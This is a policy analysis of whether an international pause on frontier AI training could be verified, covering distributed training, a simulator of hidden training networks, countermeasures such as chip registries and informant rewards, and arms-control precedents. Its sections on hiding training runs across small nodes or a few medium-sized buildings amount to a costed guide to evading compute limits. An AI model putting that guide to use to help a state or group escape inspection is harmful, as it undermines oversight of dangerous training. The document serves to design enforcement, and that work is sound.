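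Pluralis-8B matters more for a pause because it was trained on consumer graphics cards, most of which a registry of AI chips would leave out. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The system split the model into seven parts, so no participant needed to hold all of it. For the same computing power, it did 63 percent as much training as a group of H100s in one place would have, and the model was nearly as good as one trained centrally. But the scale was small, and the same network would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

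*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, using large data centers rather than small nodes. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary links between data centers can provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Observers looking for new cable trenches between sites might therefore find none.

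The method also keeps working when a site fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest. A group that drops out can catch up later. The researchers used about a thousand real chips and simulated failures among as many as 2.4 million. During a pause, closing one site might not stop a forbidden run, so inspectors would have to act at several sites at once.

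In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers would have to contribute an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to medical research, could have done about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI data center and a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

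This is less reassuring for a pause for two reasons. A government that has already diverted chips doesn't need volunteers, and the cap would stay fixed while training methods improved. If runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^24 FLOP within three months and 10^26 in less than two years. No larger run has yet confirmed that trend, but internet training would not have to catch up with the frontier to break a strict cap.

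### Simulating a hidden network

Nobody has publicly completed a training run above the MIRI draft's cap on nodes small enough to escape registration. Rahman therefore built a simulator at MIRI and published the results on May 28, 2026. It assumes that no node exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, that connections carry 100 megabits a second and that the operator has about two years. These are the cheapest arrangements it found:

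| Target | FLOP | Nodes | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's cap | 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3×10^24 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8×10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9×10^25 |
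| California's SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

The last column estimates how much computation a well-planned run in a single data center would need to produce an equally good model. To get it, the simulator multiplies the operations that the chips perform by two penalties:

quality-adjusted FLOP = operations performed × η × χ

The efficiency penalty, η, covers the losses from distributing the work. Going many steps without an exchange reduces efficiency by about 2 to 10 percent, and compression reduces it by about 1 percent. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many different copies of the model, which can waste 10 to 85 percent of the computation. If the operator divides the model among several nodes, compressing the intermediate results adds another loss.

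The quality penalty, χ, comes from limited memory. A small node can't hold a very large model, so the operator has to train a smaller one on far more data than is ideal. At 10^26 FLOP, the model would be trained on 51 times the ideal amount. It would keep improving, but much more slowly than a larger model given the same computation.

For the 10^26 run, η is 0.39 and χ is 0.21. The chips would have to perform about 2.5×10^26 operations. Multiplying by η gives 10^26, the figure in the target column, and multiplying that by χ gives 2.1×10^25. The distributed run therefore uses twelve operations for every one that a good centralized run would need.

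Returns on hardware spending diminish steeply. An operator who moved from the 10^25 target to 10^26 would spend more than 120 times as much on hardware, but the quality-adjusted figure would rise only 3.3-fold. The last $1.5 billion would raise it by about a tenth. Under these rules, even a very rich operator would get little beyond 2×10^25, roughly the computation used to train GPT-4. With today's training methods, the resulting model would be much better than GPT-4 but far behind the frontier.

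The registration limit does little to prevent a training run of 10^24 FLOP, at the bottom of the table. Two nodes would be enough, and by the MIRI draft's arithmetic, a single group of 16 H100s could reach that figure in two years. Distributed training makes such a violation faster but isn't necessary for it.

### How reliable the simulation is

The main efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights, using at most 16 copies of the model. The simulator extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman is confident that hidden nodes could exceed the existing and proposed thresholds but much less confident about exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. For example, more cautious assumptions about dividing a model into eight parts would cut the quality-adjusted result for 2,000 nodes by 49 percent.

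The conversion from a model's quality to an equivalent amount of computation is also uncertain, because it relies on a formula that earlier researchers fitted to runs of up to 6×10^23 FLOP. For larger runs, the formula could err in either direction, so hidden training could be more or less effective than the last column indicates. The costs and numbers of nodes don't depend on this formula.

Some of Rahman's assumptions favor the operator, namely that it has tens of trillions of tokens of good training data and never has to repeat any, that every node reports on time, and that the operator is willing to risk discovery for two years. A six-month run would produce a weaker model but would still exceed the thresholds.

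Other evidence suggests that the simulator is too cautious. It originally assumed 16-fold compression, but Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold with almost no loss, so Rahman raised the setting to 150. The quality penalty is also too harsh on slightly undersized models, because developers often choose smaller models to make inference cheaper. *SPICE* (November 2026) described a method in which nodes send fewer numbers to more of their peers. The method limits the quality lost as the number of copies grows, and this loss is the largest source of inefficiency in most of the simulated runs. If the method works with hundreds of copies of a large model, hidden training would be cheaper than the table suggests.

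Cruz is more skeptical. Cruz writes that adding full copies of a model brings diminishing returns "beyond a couple dozen nodes" and sees no practical way to reach the frontier with them. Cruz is promoting a rival design that divides the model among nodes, but returns also diminish in the simulation, where efficiency falls from 80 percent with two nodes to 15 percent with 625.

### Catching a scattered training run

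A network of small nodes evades the detection methods that work best on large data centers. Each node uses about as much electricity as a small business, and satellites can't pick it out. Finding a node wouldn't by itself prove a violation, because anyone may own 16 H100s without registering them. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to prove that the chips were working together.

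Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Recommended | Against states | Against private groups | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, with location checks | Yes | Medium | High | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Yes | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Yes | Medium | Medium | Low |
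| Rewards and protection for informants | Yes | Low | High | Very low |
| Caps on internet speed | No | Low | High | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | No | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments and not the results of tests. No measure gets a high rating against a state.

Slower connections would make a hidden network much more expensive. In the simulation, hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. But governments would have to slow everyone's internet to well below current speeds, which voters would be unlikely to accept. Monitoring internet traffic would be less drastic but also less useful, because most traffic is encrypted and the nodes exchange little data.

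Distributed training wastes computation, which makes a registry more effective. An operator who needs twelve times as many operations also needs many more chips, and each additional chip makes a gap in the records more likely. But the 10^26 network would contain only about 75,000 chips, less than 0.4 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so a registry that covered 99 percent of chips could still miss it. Existing chips are again the hardest to track, because most can't report their location securely and an operator could combine old, unrecorded chips with newer ones in the same run.

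#### Informants

A scattered network also needs more people than a single site does, because someone has to install and repair every node. If n people know enough to report the network and each has an independent chance q of doing so, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table assumes two such people for each node. The values of q are invented for illustration.

| Target | People who know | Chance of a report if q is 1 in 1,000 | If q is 1 in 10,000 |
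|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 68 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 1,250 | 71% | 12% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9,412 | 99.99% | 61% |

Informants are therefore a serious threat to the largest hidden networks but almost no threat to the smallest. A reward would raise q. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and Rahman would like a similar program for forbidden training. An operator would try to lower n by not telling workers such as repair technicians what the servers are for. A state can also threaten informants and their families, which helps explain the low rating against states.

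American law offers only part of this so far. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who tell the Commerce Department about illegal chip exports. The Senate approved it on May 20, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also passed it (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*), but it was still pending in the House on June 11 (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). The Act could expose the smuggling that supplies a hidden network, but it covers export violations, not training itself.

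Employees of AI companies have little protection if they report dangers that are not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and other employees broke no law. A pause would partly solve this problem, because training above the cap would itself be a violation. It would not protect an informant in a country whose government was doing the training.

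#### Money

Investigators can also look for the purchases. Rahman expects them to notice a private buyer in a market economy spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware, even if the buyer divides the orders. Banks already look for customers who split up cash deposits to stay below reporting limits. Prosecutors did find the alleged scheme by three people to divert $2.5 billion of servers and other technology to China, but a great deal of equipment may have moved by then.

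The $1.6 million for a 10^24 run would be harder to notice, since many universities and small companies spend that much on computers. A state could also pay from a secret budget or take chips directly from its own factories. Financial intelligence therefore works best against a private group trying to train a large model.

### The memory threshold

The MIRI draft's original registration limit covered only computing speed, so a node of older chips with plenty of memory could hold a large model and stay under the limit. In April 2026, MIRI added a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners must now register any cluster that exceeds either limit.

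The change reduces the largest model that an unregistered node can hold from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The operator must then accept a smaller model or divide a larger one among several nodes, which brings extra losses. For a 10^25 run, Rahman estimates that costs would rise by about 50 percent and that an equally good model would take about five times as many nodes. More nodes would also mean more informants, raising the chance of a report from 7 to 29 percent on the assumptions of the earlier table, with q at 1 in 1,000. The rule would hardly affect ordinary users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only half as much memory as the threshold.

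The threshold would mainly raise the cost of training runs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. At those two ends of the range, the cheapest arrangements the simulator found already have no more than 1,280 gigabytes in each node, so the threshold would not raise their cost.

MIRI described the change more confidently in April than Rahman's paper did in May. MIRI's post says that the new definition "closes the distributed training loophole" and nearly doubles the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models, and that an operator would be "highly unlikely" to keep a distributed training network secret. Rahman's paper concludes that the memory threshold makes evasion expensive but not impossible, that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient, and that the enforcement gap is growing. Rahman expects no single tool to defeat a determined state, but thinks registries, informants, inspections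 and intelligence work could together make hidden networks detectable again.

Much of the difference comes from the texts' assumptions. The April post assumes that governments begin by gathering and tracking a very large share of existing chips, which would leave an operator few to hide. It also assumes a network of tens of thousands of nodes, while the paper's examples range from two to 4,706 nodes. If the initial collection went well, the post's confident conclusion would be reasonable for large networks. But about 1 percent of the world's chips would be more than enough for every run in the simulation, so the paper's more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better.

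### How the debate has changed

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, raised the problem in autumn 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Ball argued that people can learn from a rule based on computing power how to evade it, since they can split a training run into parts small enough that no data center has to check who its customer is. Ball expected the necessary methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI had a reason to work on them, including companies short of electricity, universities with few chips and Chinese developers under export controls, and that prediction has held up well. Ball also thought it unlikely that millions of personal devices would ever train a model together, and nothing on that scale has happened.

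Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, called fears about decentralized training overstated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who rented large amounts of computing power from several of them. Each site would be too big to hide, and laying cables between sites would attract attention.

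The point about ownership still stands and is the best reason to think that no ordinary company could secretly train a frontier model. The point about cables is weaker now that Google has trained a model over connections that data centers already have. In the same article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI judged that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. A later Epoch AI study found it technically feasible but left doubt about whether anyone could assemble enough chips. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could make distributed training easier, and INTELLECT-2 has since provided support for that claim.

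Kryś and colleagues take a position between the two. They expect low-communication training to make runs easier to divide among cloud providers and harder to detect or shut down. But the methods don't reduce the computation a model needs, so whoever has the most chips keeps an advantage and export controls remain useful. Prime Intellect's use of a centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project than its earlier ones, supports this view. A pause would change that preference, because the operator would then have to choose between an inefficient network and a site that inspectors could find.

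### A few medium-sized buildings

A government planning to cheat would probably choose data centers between the two sizes that the debate mostly compares, giant campuses and tiny nodes. It could divide the missing 200,000 chips among 20 buildings, each close to the size below which satellites may not detect them reliably.

In a year, these buildings could perform 2.5×10^27 operations. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites reduces useful computation by a third, as in the experiment that Epoch AI cites, 20 sites would lose about 44 percent. The remaining 1.4×10^27 would be nearly three times what xAI used for Grok 4. Each building could hold a very large model, so the small nodes' severe memory problem would largely disappear. Rahman likewise finds that costs rise much less steeply with larger nodes. Nobody has published a run of this size across 20 sites, but Google's tests used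 the same kind of arrangement on a smaller scale.

Medium-sized buildings are easier to act against than small nodes. Each would be hundreds of times over the registration limit, so inspectors who found one would have a clear violation without having to prove that it was training anything. Using more buildings also increases the risk of discovery. If each of the 20 buildings had an independent 20 percent chance of being found, inspectors would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The chances would not really be independent, though, because a disguise that hides one building from satellites will probably hide the others too.

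The government could reduce that risk by using only one building. The chance of discovery would then be 20 percent on the same assumption, and the building could perform 1.2×10^26 operations in a year without distributed training. Distributed training matters most to a cheat who wants a model at or beyond today's frontier and will risk discovery at more sites.

### Which actors the advantage still covers

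Large data centers still make it easier to verify that private groups are obeying a pause if the cap is about 10^26 FLOP or higher. A company or criminal network would need billions of dollars and thousands of staff who knew about the project to reach 10^26 FLOP with unregistered nodes, and its model would be only about as good as one from a centralized run a fifth that size. Volunteers might eventually assemble enough computing power, but they would have to recruit in public. The advantage is much weaker at around 10^25 FLOP, because many organizations could obtain the $31 million and 34 nodes needed. Whether verification works at that scale depends on the chip registry, the memory threshold and the willingness of employees to talk.

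The size of data centers barely helps verify a cap of 10^24 FLOP, no matter who is breaking it. It also barely helps verify limits on further training, because an operator can start from a model that someone else has published. The MIRI draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute that volunteers used to train Covenant-72B over the internet.

For governments, whether distributed training removes the advantage depends on how many chips they can hide. A state with a few thousand hidden chips could break a strict cap but could not train a frontier model within a year, however it arranged them. With 200,000, it could plausibly train one in that time using medium-sized buildings. Inspectors would need to find at least one of those buildings early in the training run, or notice that the chips were missing before the run began.

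## Whether rival governments could rely on the evidence

A government could break a pause without hidden chips, by using a data center that everyone can see to restart work it had promised to stop. Its rivals would then need evidence early enough to respond and strong enough to justify the response.

### Three days at a visible site

Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 in early November was 946 MW of IT power. A site with that much power and Eagle Mountain's ratio of chips to power would hold about 1.07 million H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, they would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.7 days. A real site may have other chips or reach a different utilization, but no plausible difference would lengthen the run to months.

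Being able to see the site therefore doesn't guarantee a warning, because analysts could photograph it every week and still learn of the run after it had finished. Arms control inspectors visit less often. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). If inspectors visited one data center on 18 random days a year, they would have about a 13 percent chance of being there during a 2.7-day run. If they divided the visits among the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, they would reach each site about once every five and a half years.

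The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a more useful rule. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency tries to inspect often enough to catch a diversion before the state could finish building a weapon. That usually means every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. At the example site, the same rule would require a visit every two days, so it would make sense to keep inspectors on site.

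### From a violation to an advantage

Breaking a pause doesn't immediately put a country ahead. A 10^26 run is only a fifth the size of Grok 4's. At the example site, a run as large as Grok 4's would take two weeks, and the 2.5×10^27 run used to represent the frontier in earlier sections would take 68 days. The developer would then have to finish, test and use the model. Rivals may therefore have weeks or months to respond before they suffer an irreversible loss.

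Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long that period lasts. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause, and the follower secretly continues. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because about 81 percent of its progress at the start comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader can restart while still ahead if

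time to detect the violation + time to restart < time the follower needs to catch up

The right-hand side shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a violation would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start.

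Gan also calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In the example, each country values a working agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that its rival fails to answer in time at 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32 percent. That is an encouragingly low figure, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection, and that costs more. In the example, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning.

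Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, so the dates are not predictions. The general result, that a pause becomes harder to protect as chips accumulate, is more reliable and is another reason to limit chip production.

The forum post *AI Breakout Time* uses "breakout time" more broadly, to mean the time a skilled team would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The idea comes from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends two to three years, so that governments would still have one year if the estimate were badly wrong. But the post also puts fully self-improving AI only one to two years away at the current pace, so reaching the target would probably mean destroying the weights of the strongest existing models. Even this would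 set developers back only to the level of the best openly published models, which the post places six to eight months behind.

### Slowing a restart

Governments can gain time by detecting a restart sooner or by slowing it down. Continuous monitoring helps them detect it sooner. If a site is supposed to be off, a meter on its supply cable and cameras in its halls could raise an alarm within minutes. At a site that still serves customers, a quick alarm would depend on workload verification, which is not ready.

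Disabling the fast links between racks would slow the restart. Inspectors could also take an essential component out of every rack and store it under guard. If each rack holds 72 chips and each chip equals 2.5 H100s, the example site has about 6,000 racks. The table assumes that technicians can restore 100 racks a day and that each one joins the forbidden run immediately.

| Training run | Time if the chips are ready | Time if parts are missing |
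|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 minutes | 1.8 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 days | 18 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 14 days | 40 days |
| 2.5×10^27 FLOP | 68 days | 98 days |

Removing parts delays the smaller runs by a large factor but adds only a month to the largest one. The delay would be longer if the parts were in another country, or if the owner had destroyed them and had to order replacements. Dismantling the whole site would gain more time, though perhaps less than expected. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months.

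Both countries would have to remove parts, so the victim of a breakout would also restart more slowly. The delay adds about the same amount to both sides of Gan's inequality and mostly cancels out. But removing parts does make a breakout easier to detect. Technicians can't refit thousands of racks unnoticed, so inspectors guarding the parts would know about a breakout when the first parts left storage, before the owner had done much training.

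Monitoring large data centers works poorly if the danger no longer depends on large amounts of computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short, even for a country with few chips. Governments might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Verifying the deletion appears difficult because a model's weights fit on a few disks.

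### What arms control achieved

Governments have argued before about how much inspection is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were necessary because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and that neither came from a technical expert. Kennedy administration officials also disagreed among themselves about the number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

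On July 15, Khrushchev withdrew the offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which made on-site inspections unnecessary, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. An AI agreement could similarly cover only training runs so large that satellites and power data would reveal them. Governments might find such an agreement easier to sign, but AI developers would put their effort into smaller runs and later-stage training, just as the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground.

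The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means. Baker attributes this to Soviet fears that inspectors would spy. These means suited the treaty because satellites can count missile silos, which are large and fixed. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on buildings or electricity instead of training. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centers they may add. Satellites could check this fairly well, except at disguised sites. The agreement would not stop training, but it would slow the growth in computing power that shortens Gan's response time.

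The IAEA's experience is more relevant to hidden sites. Its standard safeguards focused on declared facilities and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran its weapons program in buildings next to declared facilities and came close to building a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the work. More than a hundred states have since accepted stronger rules, which let inspectors into many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors used these powers to take samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, although hardly any state has tested them.

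The IAEA seems to depend on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. The agencies also need the IAEA, because other governments have little reason to trust an accusation based on one country's secret sources. The same would probably be true of an AI pause. An American satellite image of a suspicious building in China would not persuade the Chinese government, or many neutral ones, until inspectors accepted by both sides had visited. The IAEA's process can also be slow. For 2021, it had not finished judging whether undeclared nuclear work existed in 60 of the 132 states under the stronger rules. An AI inspectorate would need to work much faster, because a training run might last only two weeks.

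Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ended years before the treaty did. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that both countries suspended them in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and that Russia prohibited them at its facilities in August 2022. Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty as a whole in 2023, the year that CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* mistakenly gives for the halt in inspections. His stated reasons included American support for Ukraine, so a dispute outside the treaty helped end its verification system. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and the two countries were not negotiating new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

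In New START's last years, the United States had to rely on its own observation. NTI's *The End of New START* describes how the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the main limits, but reported three years in a row that it could not confirm without inspections that Russia had kept to the warhead limit. Outside observation of an AI pause would probably give a similar result. Satellites could show that a country had not built another giant campus, but they could not show that its operating sites had stayed below the cap.

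### Where the comparison fails

Uranium and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, but those uses are easier to tell apart for uranium. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can measure how enriched it is. A chip can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model without any physical change.

Computation also leaves no radioactive trace. Uranium particles can remain in a building after the work has ended, as the samples from Iran showed. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not. Once the owner erases the files, the remaining evidence is any copy of the model that someone finds, the people who worked on it, and records made at the time, such as meter readings. Inspectors therefore have to collect most of their evidence while the chips are running.

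Another difference is that partial progress in AI speeds up later progress. *AI Breakout Time* notes that having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up enrichment of the other half, whereas each generation of AI models helps researchers build the next. A party that cheated on a pause could therefore make its later advances faster than its first ones, so old estimates of breakout time are unreliable.

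Daley's main reservation is about what each side stands to gain. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, in which each side accepted that the other could destroy it. A large enough lead in AI might instead give one country a lasting monopoly, and a country that expected to win would have little reason to warn its rivals. Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain in which both governments declare their large training runs and allow monitoring, but neither accepts a cap. Daley finds the comparison with arms control useful for its methods, but not as evidence that the rivals will want an agreement.

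AI has one clear advantage over nuclear technology for verification, which is that its supply chain is more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield cautioned that the case for copying nuclear institutions would be much weaker if distributed training or algorithms improved significantly, and both have improved since.

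Baker was cautiously optimistic in 2023, concluding that with enough preparation, verifying large-scale training would pose no worse problems than governments had already overcome in nuclear arms control. Baker wanted secure ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and an initial inspection system that governments could strengthen later. Engineers have made progress on ways to check chips, but governments have not set up the inspection system. Permanent on-site inspection also has a precedent in two earlier treaties, under which the United States and Russia continuously monitored the gates of a few missile factories. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

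### Visible sites as targets

A government that can find a rival's data center can also attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, on this vulnerability. Under this theory, a country would hesitate to seek dominance through AI if it expected rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could corrupt the project's data or weights, interfere with the software that handles faulty chips, or damage the cooling or power supply. The paper recommends building data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and mutual observation modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights.

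On this theory, visibility makes a pause more stable because a government that cheats at a large site risks losing that site. The commentary *Article V Chip Consolidation* says that, under its draft treaty, gathering chips at declared sites would make them easier to destroy if a country persisted in breaking the agreement.

A government considering such a treaty would have reason to keep some of its chips elsewhere, since it might fear a false accusation or an attack in a war unrelated to AI. Burying the chips or dividing them among many buildings would protect them, and Google's experiments suggest that a dispersed training run could continue after losing a site. But these measures would also make the chips much harder to verify, because from outside, dispersing chips for protection looks the same as preparing to cheat.

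Nuclear powers faced this conflict too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear bases were. But the START I treaty of 1991 let either country suspend almost the entire verification system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, on the understanding that this would be rare. A similar exemption would be much riskier in an AI pause, since two weeks without monitoring would give the example site enough time for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

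A safer rule would let governments bury or fortify declared sites as long as inspectors could still enter them and count what was inside. This would weaken the threat of sabotage, but it would remove the best legitimate reason to keep a site secret. An undeclared bunker full of AI chips would then be much stronger evidence of bad faith.

### Positions in 2026

The public debate in 2026 has mostly been about pacing AI development rather than pausing it. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say such tools are essential because companies and governments trust each other so little. They call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

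In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Every frontier company would give independent evaluators the access an employee has, and companies in democracies would coordinate limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Its reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Better verification would partly answer the first reason but would not affect the other two.

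China's government rejected the September proposal. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Amodei's essay had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, so Beijing was responding to more than a request to slow down. The Foreign Ministry said all parties should work together on AI, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Singer thinks China's position may change if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

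President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the day before China replied, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leicht concluded that Trump was not interested in pacing and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. The White House did take smaller steps. During the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit in September, it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Amodei also mentioned a White House accord that recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

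A hotline could be useful during a pause because it would let one government ask another about a warm transformer the same day. New START's compliance commission, by comparison, had to meet only twice a year. But the other government would choose what to say, so a hotline can't replace inspections.

Policy analysts are divided on whether governments could rely on the evidence. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that a slowdown is already technically possible and that only political will is missing. It compares training in secret while inspectors are on site to a plane taking off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for a known site where inspectors have good access, but not for a hidden one. Scher and colleagues likewise believe that their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it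 today, though they warn that advances in AI could undermine it.

IFP, an American think tank, is more skeptical of slowing down. It finds the term "pacing" vague and does not want governments to give up the benefits of more advanced AI lightly. It still supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centers. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes a different criticism, that coordination among democracies is too narrow. It argues that the UN General Assembly should begin work on verification methods that can function between rivals who have little trust in each other.

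### Doubts about verification and doubts about will

These disagreements mix doubts about whether to pause with doubts about whether a pause could be verified. Even if inspectors could check every chip in the world perfectly, Trump's belief that the winner of the AI race wins everything and Amodei's belief in the benefits of AI would still be arguments against stopping, and Beijing would still object to export controls. If both governments wanted a pause but had only today's tools, they would still have to worry about hidden chips and about sites that could restart in days, and they could not yet check what a large working site was computing.

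The two kinds of doubt also affect each other. Daley expects domestic opponents of an agreement to use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. Providing it would give inspectors more access and expose more secrets, which would raise new objections. A reluctant government can always ask for more inspections than the other side offers, such as seven instead of three.

Greater fear of AI would have the opposite effect. In Gan's example, a country that secretly advances alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, cheating would be worth less than cooperation even if nobody ever found out. A government that believed the risk was that high would have little reason to cheat, and its rivals could accept weaker evidence if they were sure of its belief. In September, neither Trump nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry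 spoke as though the danger were that high.
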